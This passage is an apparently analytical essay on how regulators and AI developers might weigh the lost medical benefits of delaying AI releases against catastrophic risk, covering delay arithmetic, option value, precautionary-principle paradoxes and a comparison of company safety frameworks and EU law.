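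Bostrom counts the same danger as a reason to keep any pause short once near-superintelligent systems exist, because the world would be exposed to them during the pause. This reason applies to a pause that begins after such systems have spread, but a safeguard that keeps them from spreading avoids much of the exposure.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) roughly estimates a 25% chance that the tournament's experts are right about how dangerous biology will become, a 50% chance that the pace of science can still affect when the danger starts, and a 50% chance that faster science can't bring safety sooner. Multiplying these gives a 6.25% chance that faster science makes extinction meaningfully more likely. On the same odds, there is a 12.5% chance that the danger is real and that faster science would bring safety sooner, so biology doesn't strongly support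 either side of the argument about AI safeguards. The paper recommends treating faster science and protection against new technologies as separate goals.

### Thorstad's doubts

The discussion of the impersonal view here assumes that humanity has a long future to lose. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris condenses in *Summary* (2023). People who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction usually think the risk is high, but Thorstad argues that a high risk, if it persists, makes the future short and therefore worth much less.

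Suppose every century carries the same risk $c$ of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth $v$. The expected value of the whole future is

$$V = (1-c)\frac{v}{c}$$

If we cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later centuries' risk unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by $fc$. The future beyond it is worth $v/c$, so the gain is $fc \times v/c = fv$, which doesn't depend on $c$. Removing *all* of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 2% or 20%. That is a large gain, but far less than the value of $10^{23}$ people living for a billion years.

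If a risk of one in six recurred every century, humanity could expect to last about 550 years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about five and a half years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million.

Thorstad considers ways to rescue the larger figure. Assuming that each century is better than the last helps only modestly unless the improvement is very fast. A "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there, would restore it. Thorstad thinks people have asserted this more than they have defended it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and their Kuznets curve is an attempt to explain why the risk would fall. Thorstad objected that an early draft tied the risk to how much people consume, when the risks people fear come mostly from new technology. In the later model, technology can raise the risk directly, which Trammell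 and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection. The model still depends on governments spending sensibly on safety, and they cite work arguing that real policy is far from that.

Critics of AI safeguards also take a side in this dispute when they claim that AI would end the other existential risks, because that claim assumes that the time of perils is real and that AI is the way out. If the assumption is right, the future is probably long, and on the impersonal view a failed launch would forfeit all of it. Critics can then weigh the background risk against the transition risk, point for point, but the patients who die during a delay barely affect the comparison. If the assumption is wrong, those patients count for much more, but critics can no longer argue that delay keeps humanity from safety.

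## Uncertainty, irreversibility and assumptions shared by both sides

The largest figures on both sides also depend on the assumption that AI will become extremely capable. An AI that can't outdo human researchers won't end ageing or stop the next engineered pandemic, and it probably won't overpower humanity either. Anyone who doubts the assumption should expect less benefit and less danger.

Both critics and advocates of AI safeguards can easily doubt only the other side's predictions. A critic might call extinction science fiction and then promise that AI will end cancer, while an advocate might warn of superintelligence but dismiss the predicted cures as marketing.

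The earlier break-even calculation considered a worldwide one-year delay. If AI would prevent every death, and the delay cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the delay saves 82 million lives on average and forgoes 62 million. But there might be only a 20% chance that AI becomes this capable.

| | Lives saved | Lives forgone | Forgone per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 82m | 62m | 0.76 |
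| Discount the benefits only | 82m | 12.4m | 0.15 |
| Discount the danger only | 16.4m | 62m | 3.8 |
| Discount both | 16.4m | 12.4m | 0.76 |

Discounting both sides leaves the ratio unchanged, but discounting only one shifts it fivefold, which is enough to reverse the decision if every life counts equally.

The doubt still affects whether the delay is worth the money, because the net saving falls from 20 million lives to 4 million while the bill for salaries and idle computers stays the same. So a sceptic about AI has a good reason to call a safeguard poor value for money, but not to say that it causes more deaths than it prevents.

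Only the shared assumption needs the same probability on both sides. An AI might be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and still be unable to stop ageing. If an AI that could cause a catastrophe has a 50% chance of also being able to stop ageing, the lives forgone halve again, to 6.2 million. The discount should not apply to benefits and dangers that need no great advance, such as better reading of scans or help with a known virus.

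Claims about the dangers and benefits of highly capable AI should therefore meet the same standard of evidence. A regulator that accepts expert forecasts as evidence of the dangers should also accept them as evidence of the benefits. If it requires trial results before accepting that a cure works, it should explain why a plausible story is enough for extinction.

### Reasons for unequal standards

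The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one of the respectable explanations, which is based on how much harm different mistakes do. In ordinary science, a false discovery is usually worse than a missed one because it misleads later research. But if a regulator wrongly declares a chemical safe, people may be poisoned, so the regulator should act on weaker evidence of harm than a scientist would require. Toxicologists do something like this when they divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to set a limit for humans.

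This works well when the other mistake only wastes money. In her argument for precaution on climate change, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares a "Methane Nightmare" with "Unnecessary Expenditure" (also reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the unnecessary precaution kills patients, the two mistakes are much closer in severity, and a hundredfold margin on one side could do a lot of harm.

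Calculating the expected loss also accounts for how serious a mistake would be, without changing the standard of evidence. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), an early workshop draft, gives an example about fire insurance. An optimistic adviser puts the chance of your house burning down at 1 in 10,000, a pessimistic one puts it at 1 in 1,000, and you think the optimist has a 60% chance of being right. The policy costs $200 and would pay out $500,000 if the house burned down. Its average payout is about $230, so you should buy it even though you find the optimist more convincing. Multiplying the probability by the loss already gives the pessimist extra influence, so accepting weaker evidence from the pessimist as well would count the loss twice.

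The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued for giving prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that systematically discounting evidence on one side distorts our picture of the world and may do more harm than good in the long run. Defenders reply that regulators can act cautiously without scientists changing their beliefs. That answers the objection about science, but Jonas's rule gives no reason to favor either side when both predict catastrophe, as they do when critics say that delay leaves humanity exposed to engineered pandemics.

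A better reason for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer holds the evidence. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its developer has an incentive not to look for harm. Requiring the developer to prove safety removes that incentive, even when lives are at stake on both sides. This justifies making the developer produce the evidence, but it doesn't justify giving that evidence less weight once it is available.

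Equal standards also can't mean requiring the same kind of evidence from both sides. Nobody can run a trial of extinction the way a company can test a drug on a thousand patients. Several failed trials are good evidence that a treatment doesn't work, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the safety of systems more capable than any yet built. A regulator should therefore accept indirect evidence of danger more readily where direct evidence is impossible to get, and likewise accept indirect evidence of benefit more readily for treatments that nobody could have tested yet.

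### If rivals will go ahead anyway

Developers can also apply an assumption about their competitors to one side only. Suppose a safeguard would save 300 lives and forgo 100 if the developer had no competitors. The developer argues that the safeguard is pointless because rivals will soon release something similar and create 90% of the danger anyway.

If that is true, the safeguard saves only 30 lives. But the rivals' models will also supply 90% of the benefit, so the safeguard forgoes only 10. A developer that adjusts only its estimate of the danger compares 30 with 100 and concludes that it should release. If it applies the same assumption to both sides, the safeguard still saves three lives for each one it forgoes. The rivals do change the financial case, since the developer loses as much revenue as before, or more, while saving a tenth as many lives.

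The two sides don't always shrink equally. Imagine two companies whose models would each find the same cures and each carry a separate 1% chance of catastrophe. If both release, the total risk is 1.99%. If one holds back, the risk falls by 0.99 points and patients lose almost nothing, because they get the cures from the other company. Here the rival's existence strengthens the case for the safeguard. (This depends on the dangers being separate. If both models share the same flaw, one release may be as dangerous as two.)

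The argument reverses if the rival is more reckless. Suppose a careful developer's launch carries a 1% risk, a careless rival's carries 3%, and whoever launches first prevents the other from launching. A delay that lets the rival launch first then adds two percentage points of risk. The careful developer would have to show both that its own system is safer and that launching first would stop the rival, because if the rival launches anyway, the world faces both risks.

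Weighing the risks against the benefits requires numerical estimates, which developers have been slow to publish. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks described a process for estimating the probability of the risks. The paper singles out Anthropic for publishing no estimate comparing the risk it creates with the risk it removes, and its authors suspect that competitive pressure discourages honest accounting. Their publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned about superintelligence, and they think disaster is its most likely result. Yet they propose a surprisingly mild test, which would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. This is a disproportion factor of 1.

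### Keeping the choice open

Both sides can say that the harm they fear is permanent. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Economists use the term more narrowly, for decisions that take away later choices.

The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

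The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. With slightly simplified numbers, clearing it for farmland now is worth 200. Keeping it is worth 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, which averages 190 at even odds. A planner who had to decide once and for all would therefore clear the forest.

The planner could also wait to find out how much the information is worth, and clear the forest later only if it is worth little. Late clearing is worth 140, so waiting is worth the average of 320 and 140, or 230, which is 30 more than clearing now. This extra 30 is the option value (strictly, the "quasi-option value") of waiting. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn something before taking that step.

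The same reasoning applies to a medical research model, again with illustrative figures. The model has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it will kill 10,000 people. If it is safe, releasing it will save 2,000 people, 300 of them in the first year.

- Releasing it now saves 1,800 lives and kills 1,000 people on average, a net gain of 800.
- Waiting a year forgoes 270 lives on average, which is 300 multiplied by the 90% chance that the model is safe.
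- If the year's research has a chance $q$ of exposing a dangerous model, and the developer then shelves it, waiting prevents $1000q$ deaths on average.

Waiting is worthwhile if $q$ is above 27%. As in Bostrom's model of safety testing, waiting achieves nothing if the developer would release the model whatever the research found.

The patients' deaths are permanent, and the figure of 270 includes them in full. But the developer can still release the model next year, whereas extinction removes every later choice. The argument that a delayed technology can still arrive is sound to that extent. It is a reason to add option value to the case for waiting, but not to leave out the patients. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered and waiting allows warming that can't be reversed.

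A delay preserves the choice only if somebody can end it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the delay hardens into a permanent ban, which would forgo the model's benefits for good. Waiting is then worthwhile only if

$$0.8 \times (530 + 1000q) > 800$$

where 530 is the net gain from releasing a year late without having learned anything. The research now needs a 47% chance of exposing a dangerous model, up from 27%. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that a delay can miss a window of opportunity altogether.

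### Slow adoption while harms come to light

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) contains the most developed model of this kind for AI. In the model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, it causes damage in every sector still using it, and some sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so assuming that AI becomes very capable raises both the benefits and the harms.

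In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors would then be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. People learn about the risk simply by waiting. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

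Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. Their formula gives these starting dates:

| Growth of the new technology | Least dangerous sectors start | Most dangerous sectors start |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | after 18 years | after 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | after 9 years | after 59 years |

The old technology grows at 2% in both cases. Surprisingly, the last column shows that a *better* technology should take longer to arrive, because faster growth also makes the damage grow faster. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that never ends and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount. If it grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times that amount. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but a short delay removes only a small part of them. Longer lifespans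 hardly changed the answer in Bostrom's timing model for a similar reason.

Those dates shouldn't be taken as advice. The 59-year figure depends heavily on 3.8% being so close to the discount rate. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit at first. If it started out 50% better, with growth of 2.6%, the least dangerous sectors should switch immediately and the most dangerous after 29 years instead of 43. Critics who think AI is about to produce cures are in effect disputing the assumption that the new technology starts out no better.

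The disaster is also milder than extinction, since people survive it and those who can go back to the old technology do. The model measures harm in lost output and does not account for patients separately.

Acemoglu and Lensman's more useful result concerns the order in which sectors adopt a new technology. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt too early, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt first because the harm falls on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors decide for themselves. For AI, this would favour restrictions on particular uses over a general pause.

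### Harms that appear only in use

Time alone may teach us very little. In *Quasi-Option Value*, the economist Michael Hanemann (1985) noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms appear only when people use the technology. Suppose using an AI system for a year brings a benefit of 1 and, if the system is harmful, damage of 4. If people learn nothing from using it, the system is worth using only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%.

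Now suppose a year of full use would reveal the harm, and the regulator could then withdraw the system. At a 30% chance of harm, the first year loses 0.2 on average. The second gains 0.7, because there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and keeps running, and otherwise it is gone. Using it is therefore worthwhile, and remains so up to a 40% chance of harm if both years count equally. (The manuscript of January 2024 has a minus sign where the formula needs a plus, which would give 67%.)

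If nobody can withdraw the system, an optimistic regulator who would otherwise have allowed full use should hold back somewhat. A pessimistic regulator who would have allowed no use may want to allow a little in order to learn.

Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which depend on how millions of people respond, and a laboratory can't reproduce that response. It is also hard to predict how a school will change once every pupil has an AI tutor. For such harms, a long delay could mean losing the benefits without the regulator learning anything.

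This doesn't carry over to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Developers can still learn from smaller failures of weaker systems, or by giving a few hospitals access first. But a small trial may not reveal a danger that arises only at scale, or only in a more capable system. Gans's model supports staged release when early failures are survivable and we can learn something from them about later ones.

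### When both sides claim infinite stakes

Some people would say that human extinction is infinitely bad. If so, any chance of extinction carries infinite expected harm. A safeguard that lowers transition risk then prevents infinite expected harm. If it also prolongs exposure to pandemics, it forgoes an infinite expected benefit, and the ratio between the two is undefined.

The disproportion factor doesn't solve this problem. The sacrifice rule lets a developer refuse a safeguard only if the lives forgone exceed ten times the lives saved. If both numbers are infinite, the developer may not refuse, because ten times infinity is still infinity. If we instead treat *releasing* the model as the precaution, against pandemics, the developer may not refuse that either. Subtracting the lives saved from the lives forgone doesn't help, because infinity minus infinity is also undefined.

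This is an old problem in discussions of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. Rendall quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's reply that you could have a hamburger instead. You might still end up believing in God afterward, so having the hamburger also has infinite expected value.

Treating the loss on only one side as infinite gives an answer, but a terrible one. If extinction is infinitely bad and patients' deaths are only finitely bad, any cut in extinction risk, however small, justifies letting any number of patients die.

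### Manson's objection to mere possibility

A precautionary rule can have the same problem without mentioning infinity. The philosopher Neil Manson divided such rules into three parts in a 2002 paper, as *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains. A rule specifies the damage that triggers it, how much we must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and what we should then do.

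Manson criticized a version of the precautionary principle that he called the "catastrophe principle". It requires precautions against any activity that might possibly lead to catastrophe, even when there is almost no evidence that it will. He objected that the precaution might possibly lead to catastrophe too. For example, cutting carbon emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which brings militarists to power, who start a nuclear war.

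A rule against any action that could possibly lead to human extinction can forbid both releasing a medical AI model and withholding it. Releasing the model might lead to extinction by steps nobody can rule out, and withholding it might leave humanity without a vaccine against a virus that kills everyone. The developer has to do one or the other, so it cannot follow the rule.

Defenders of precaution answer that serious versions of the principle don't respond to every conceivable danger, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel turns this into a consistency requirement that a rule must not recommend against the precaution it prescribes. Steel would choose the weakest standard of evidence at which the rule meets this requirement.

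### Finite values, thresholds and direct comparison

Steel's method is one solution, but Turner and Hartzell identify a problem with any evidence threshold. If it is too low, Manson's objection applies again, and if it is too high, the rule no longer applies under uncertainty, where people wanted to use it. The choice of threshold can also decide the result. A regulator that counted only dangers with a historical precedent would count pandemics and ignore an AI takeover. To be consistent, it should also ignore the claim that AI would prevent the pandemic, which has no precedent either. Thresholds can also hide risks that add up. If regulators ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000, twenty releases with a risk of 1 in 20,000 each create an uncounted total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

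Rendall prefers to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities still matter. Far-fetched scenarios then have little effect on the decision, because we usually have no more reason to expect disaster from acting than from not acting. A danger with a well-understood mechanism gets more weight. But somebody has to choose the size of that loss, and the choice matters a great deal for AI, since including future generations made the break-even figure for a one-year delay millions of times smaller.

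If both sides claim that humanity's survival is at stake, there is no need to choose a number. Let the loss be $V$ on either side. If a delay cuts the transition risk by $p$ and adds $q$ to the background risk, the ratio of harm to benefit is

$$\frac{qV}{pV} = \frac{q}{p}$$

for any finite $V$, however large. The earlier comparison of transition risk with background risk relied on this.

Comparing only probabilities of catastrophe ignores deaths from other causes. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion and a million patients die because of it. A rule based on that comparison would still require the safeguard. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that this is a general weakness of rules that put catastrophic risk first, and that the two kinds of exception that would prevent it each violate a condition that any good rule should meet. If we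 treat extinction as a finite loss, we can weigh the patients' deaths against it. If extinction would mean the loss of a trillion lives, including those of future people, the safeguard saves one life on average. Extinction would have to mean the loss of a million trillion lives for the expected number of lives saved to equal the million patients lost.

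## Who may rely on lost benefits, and what they must show

In the opening case, the developer estimates how many patients a safeguard would harm. It knows the model best, but it can't sell the model until release, so it also stands to gain revenue from any argument it makes on behalf of patients.

The sums are large. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). A delay that took 1% off that valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion. (Their newsletter isn't neutral either. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, which led a public statement criticizing the company the day before the sale.)

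Self-interest doesn't always favor release. Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so caution has commercial rewards too. A developer's motives therefore prove little either way, and its evidence must be sufficient without them.

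A regulator can sometimes preserve much of the claimed benefit while removing most of the revenue. If a developer says that cancer patients will die during a delay, for example, the regulator could let it supply only cancer researchers, at cost. A developer that refused might still be sincere, since running a small service is a nuisance, but it would have a harder time arguing that patients were its main concern.

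### The burden of proof

HSE puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, and makes that burden heavier by refusing to accept cost-benefit analysis as a reason to do less than good practice requires. This is sensible because whoever established the practice has already considered its cost, its feasibility and the risk that remains. A firm that follows the practice doesn't need to repeat the calculation, while a firm that wants to do less is redoing it with figures it chose itself.

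AI has much less settled practice to protect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of 12 developers. All 12 include safeguards on deployment, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A regulator could reasonably treat having some filter on dangerous biology as good practice, but it would be harder to say the same of the exact point at which one company's filter refuses a question.

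*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that emerging AI safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. The established standards also disagree about benefits. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes missed opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. A developer that prefers ISO 31000 can describe a lost cure as a risk, but Guide 51 has no obvious place for it. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because it is meant for settings where protecting human life comes first.

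Removing an existing safeguard is harder to justify than never adopting it. HSE says that relaxing a control will be "exceptional", and gives two examples in which the danger has fallen: new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or far fewer people are now at risk. Neither example covers a precaution that proved more burdensome than expected, so they would give little support to a developer that wanted to switch off a biology filter because it was slowing vaccine research.

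This strictness is useful because it stops a developer from recalculating until it gets the answer it wants. But it is justified only if somebody weighed the lost benefits properly the first time. If the developer installed its filter in a hurry and never considered the patients, treating the matter as settled would leave that mistake uncorrected. A fair compromise would let the developer present new evidence about lost benefits while the filter stays on.

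### Three ways to divide the decision

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to weigh the public benefits itself. The best argument for this is that the developer knows the most about the model. Nobody else has used it before release, and the developer could discover within days that a filter was refusing vaccine researchers, and fix it. The weakness is that the developer has a conflict of interest, which affects its final decision as well as its choice of which benefits to look for and which tests to run.

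A regulator has no revenue at stake and can see every company's claims at once. Suppose three developers each say that a delay would cause the same 1,000 deaths, because each expects to find the same cure. Their claims add up to 3,000 deaths, but the true figure is 1,000 if all three wait and perhaps zero if only one does. A regulator would notice this discrepancy, which each developer has a reason to overlook.

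The regulator still depends on the developers for most of its information, and it has its own bias toward caution. People will blame it if it permits a release that ends in disaster, but patients will probably never find out if it forbids one that would have led to a cure. An official could therefore delay a model for years without hearing from the people harmed by the delay.

Under the third arrangement, which resembles the nuclear review's proposal for reactors, ministers first decide how much risk society should tolerate for the sake of medicine and science. The developer must then meet that standard, and the only grounds it may give for refusing a further safeguard are its own money, time and trouble.

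This leaves the choice to people voters can remove, and it stops anyone from counting the same benefit twice. For example, ministers might normally tolerate a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a disaster, but accept 1 in a million from medical AI because it saves lives. If a developer at that limit then asks to drop a filter because the filter slows medicine, it is using the benefit to the same patients to justify a second relaxation.

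Its main weakness is that the standard can become outdated. A limit set when models could only summarize papers may be badly wrong once they can design vaccines, and ministers can take years to revise it. For catastrophic risks, this approach still seems the best of the three, provided that developers can ask for an early revision when they have new evidence. Whether to accept a small chance of mass death in exchange for faster cures is a political question, and neither a company nor an inspector has much authority to answer it for everyone else.

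### What AI frameworks and laws let benefits do

At present, developers make most of these decisions. Among them, Anthropic gives benefits the largest role. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether the company believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy covers catastrophic risks, including existential ones, but sets no rule for how much benefit would justify a given risk. Anthropic could therefore accept some chance of catastrophe for the sake of medicine without saying how large a chance would be too much.

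The company used to promise something firmer. The first version of the policy listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the pace to less careful ones. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. (It makes a related promise for the case where all its competitors can offer such an argument.)

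As a result, benefits count most toward justifying Anthropic's decisions when it has close rivals, which is also when the fewest benefits would be lost if it held back. If the company relies on rivals' risks to defend a decision in a high-risk industry, it must describe how their models compare with its own and list the benefits of continuing. The policy doesn't require it to estimate what share of those benefits the rivals would provide anyway.

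The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If an argument based on rivals' risks plays a major role in it, the decision also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust don't need to approve a decision based on lost cures, but they hear about it afterwards.

Outside reviewers can check some of this work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether it did. So an outsider can disagree in public about the danger. The policy lists four topics for external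 reviewers, and none of them is the size of the benefits, though a reviewer may dispute any key claim. (Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude, the company's own model, which hardly counts as an outsider.)

Meta uses benefits more narrowly. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) allows the company to deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk "to that of a moderate or lower model", however many patients the model might save. In a separate section on benefits, Meta says that considering them helps it choose safeguards that control the risk "without also eliminating the benefits". This is a sensible role for benefits, because it means choosing whichever of two adequate safeguards preserves more of them.

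Meta's new framework lets the company continue developing a model at the critical level of risk with sufficient safeguards, whereas the 2025 version required it to stop. But the new framework also covers any model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, while the old one covered only models that would uniquely enable one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds in terms of harm, and neither they nor the European Union mention benefits in the wording quoted here. In the versions of their policies METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model, and Google DeepMind sets its thresholds at abilities that may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. The European Union, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks companies to define risk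 tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and lets them add other measures, such as risk estimates.

| Instrument | Operative words | Can benefits offset catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "justified by corresponding benefits" | Yes, with no stated limit |
| Meta, April 2026 | reduce risk to "moderate or lower" | No, but they guide the choice of safeguard |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "sufficiently minimize" | Not in the deployment rule |
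| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "heightened risk of severe harm" | Not in the thresholds |
| EU code of practice | "in terms of model capabilities" | Not in the risk tiers |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, hasn't yet produced a standard to compare with these. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly an employee's access. His outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced models. None is a rule for weighing benefits, although he gives AI's benefits as one reason not to stop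 development altogether.

### "As far as possible" in Europe

A rule that leaves benefits out may not stop companies from considering them. The European Union learned this from regulating medical devices, before it argued over the same wording in its AI Act.

Article 9 of the Act covers risk management for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs and education, and wasn't written for extinction risks. The European Commission's 2021 draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase that Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, trace to the medical devices regulation. That regulation defines the phrase as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the draft AI Act left out the definition.

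The definition matters to patients. Suppose an insulin pump shuts down whenever it detects a possible fault. The shutdowns prevent some overdoses, but too many leave patients without insulin. Under the medical definition, the manufacturer may stop adding shutdowns once they do more harm than good. Without that definition, "as far as possible" seems to require still more.

The Commission was stricter about costs. In 2010 it objected to a standard that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP, and the revised standard left no room for "economic considerations". Together, the European rules for devices are almost the reverse of HSE's. A manufacturer can justify stopping risk reduction because patients would lose a benefit, but not because of its own costs. This suits a device better than a general-purpose model, because the patient who risks an insulin overdose is also the person who needs the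 insulin.

Manufacturers kept taking money into account. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when a product was safe enough to sell, and some consultants advised clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that an open test of reasonableness is more trustworthy than a strict rule that firms quietly work around. AI frameworks could have the same problem. A company that can't mention lost cures may still let them influence what it considers "sufficient" or "acceptable", and outsiders would then have no estimate to check.

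The European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and that developers reduce them "as far as technically feasible" and weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits. The EU AI Act adopted in 2024 includes the phrase about technical feasibility but not the clause about benefits.

### What a developer should have to show

A regulator that hears arguments about lost benefits should ask for them in a form it can check. Suppose a developer's filter blocks every request about making viruses more contagious, whoever sends it. The developer wants to remove the filter because it holds back vaccine research.

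The developer should first have to say which research the filter blocks, who is doing it and which patients would gain. A general claim such as "AI will transform medicine" isn't enough. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows that a company can be this specific. According to its foreword, the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. In Burkina Faso, digital dashboards that Claude made from clinic registers flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

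These examples are specific, but they don't show how many lives were saved. A faster report saves lives only if somebody acts on it sooner. People also got these benefits while Anthropic was running biology filters on its public models, so the examples are better evidence of what people can do with a filtered model than of the benefits lost to the filter.

The developer therefore also needs a causal estimate of the benefits lost to this particular filter. It could get one by experiment. If forty vetted laboratories applied for an exemption, for example, the developer could grant it to twenty chosen at random. After six months, an independent panel would compare the laboratories' progress without knowing which had the exemption. This would replace the least reliable guess in the calculation with a measurement, although it would measure research progress rather than count lives.

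The developer should also vary the assumptions behind its estimate, as HSE expects duty-holders to do. If plausible changes to those assumptions change the conclusion, the developer hasn't yet made its case and the filter should stay.

The filter's own benefit needs the same scrutiny. In one example of an acceptable standard, Meta requires safe responses to at least 80% of the prompts in a biological weapons test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. A model that only just passed could still give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the prompts that use those methods. Assuming that the filter stops all misuse would therefore greatly overstate the number of lives it saves.

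### A blanket block or vetted access

The developer should also have to show that no other safeguard would keep most of the benefit. For a biology filter, the obvious alternative is to exempt researchers the developer has vetted.

Say that without any filter there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model to start an outbreak that kills 100 million people. That is 1,000 deaths a year on average. A blanket block prevents 90% of them, but it also costs 1,200 lives a year in delayed vaccines. Vetted access lets through the researchers who do 90% of the useful work. It prevents slightly fewer outbreaks, because a vetted user might turn out to be dangerous or have an account stolen. (All these figures are illustrative.)

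| | Lives saved a year | Lives forgone a year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blanket block | 900 | 1,200 | −300 |
| Vetted access | 850 | 120 | +730 |

The developer is right that the blanket block does more harm than good, but the developer should not remove the filter, because vetted access saves 730 more lives than no filter. Once vetted access is available, the developer can rely only on the 120 lives it still forgoes as lost benefits.

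Vetted access would be better than no filter even if the exemptions leaked so badly that it prevented only 13% of the expected deaths, because it needs to save just over 120 lives. But the exemptions here give up 50 lives' worth of protection to recover 90% of the lives the blanket block forgoes. If the block forgoes fewer than about 56 lives a year, it is better without exemptions.

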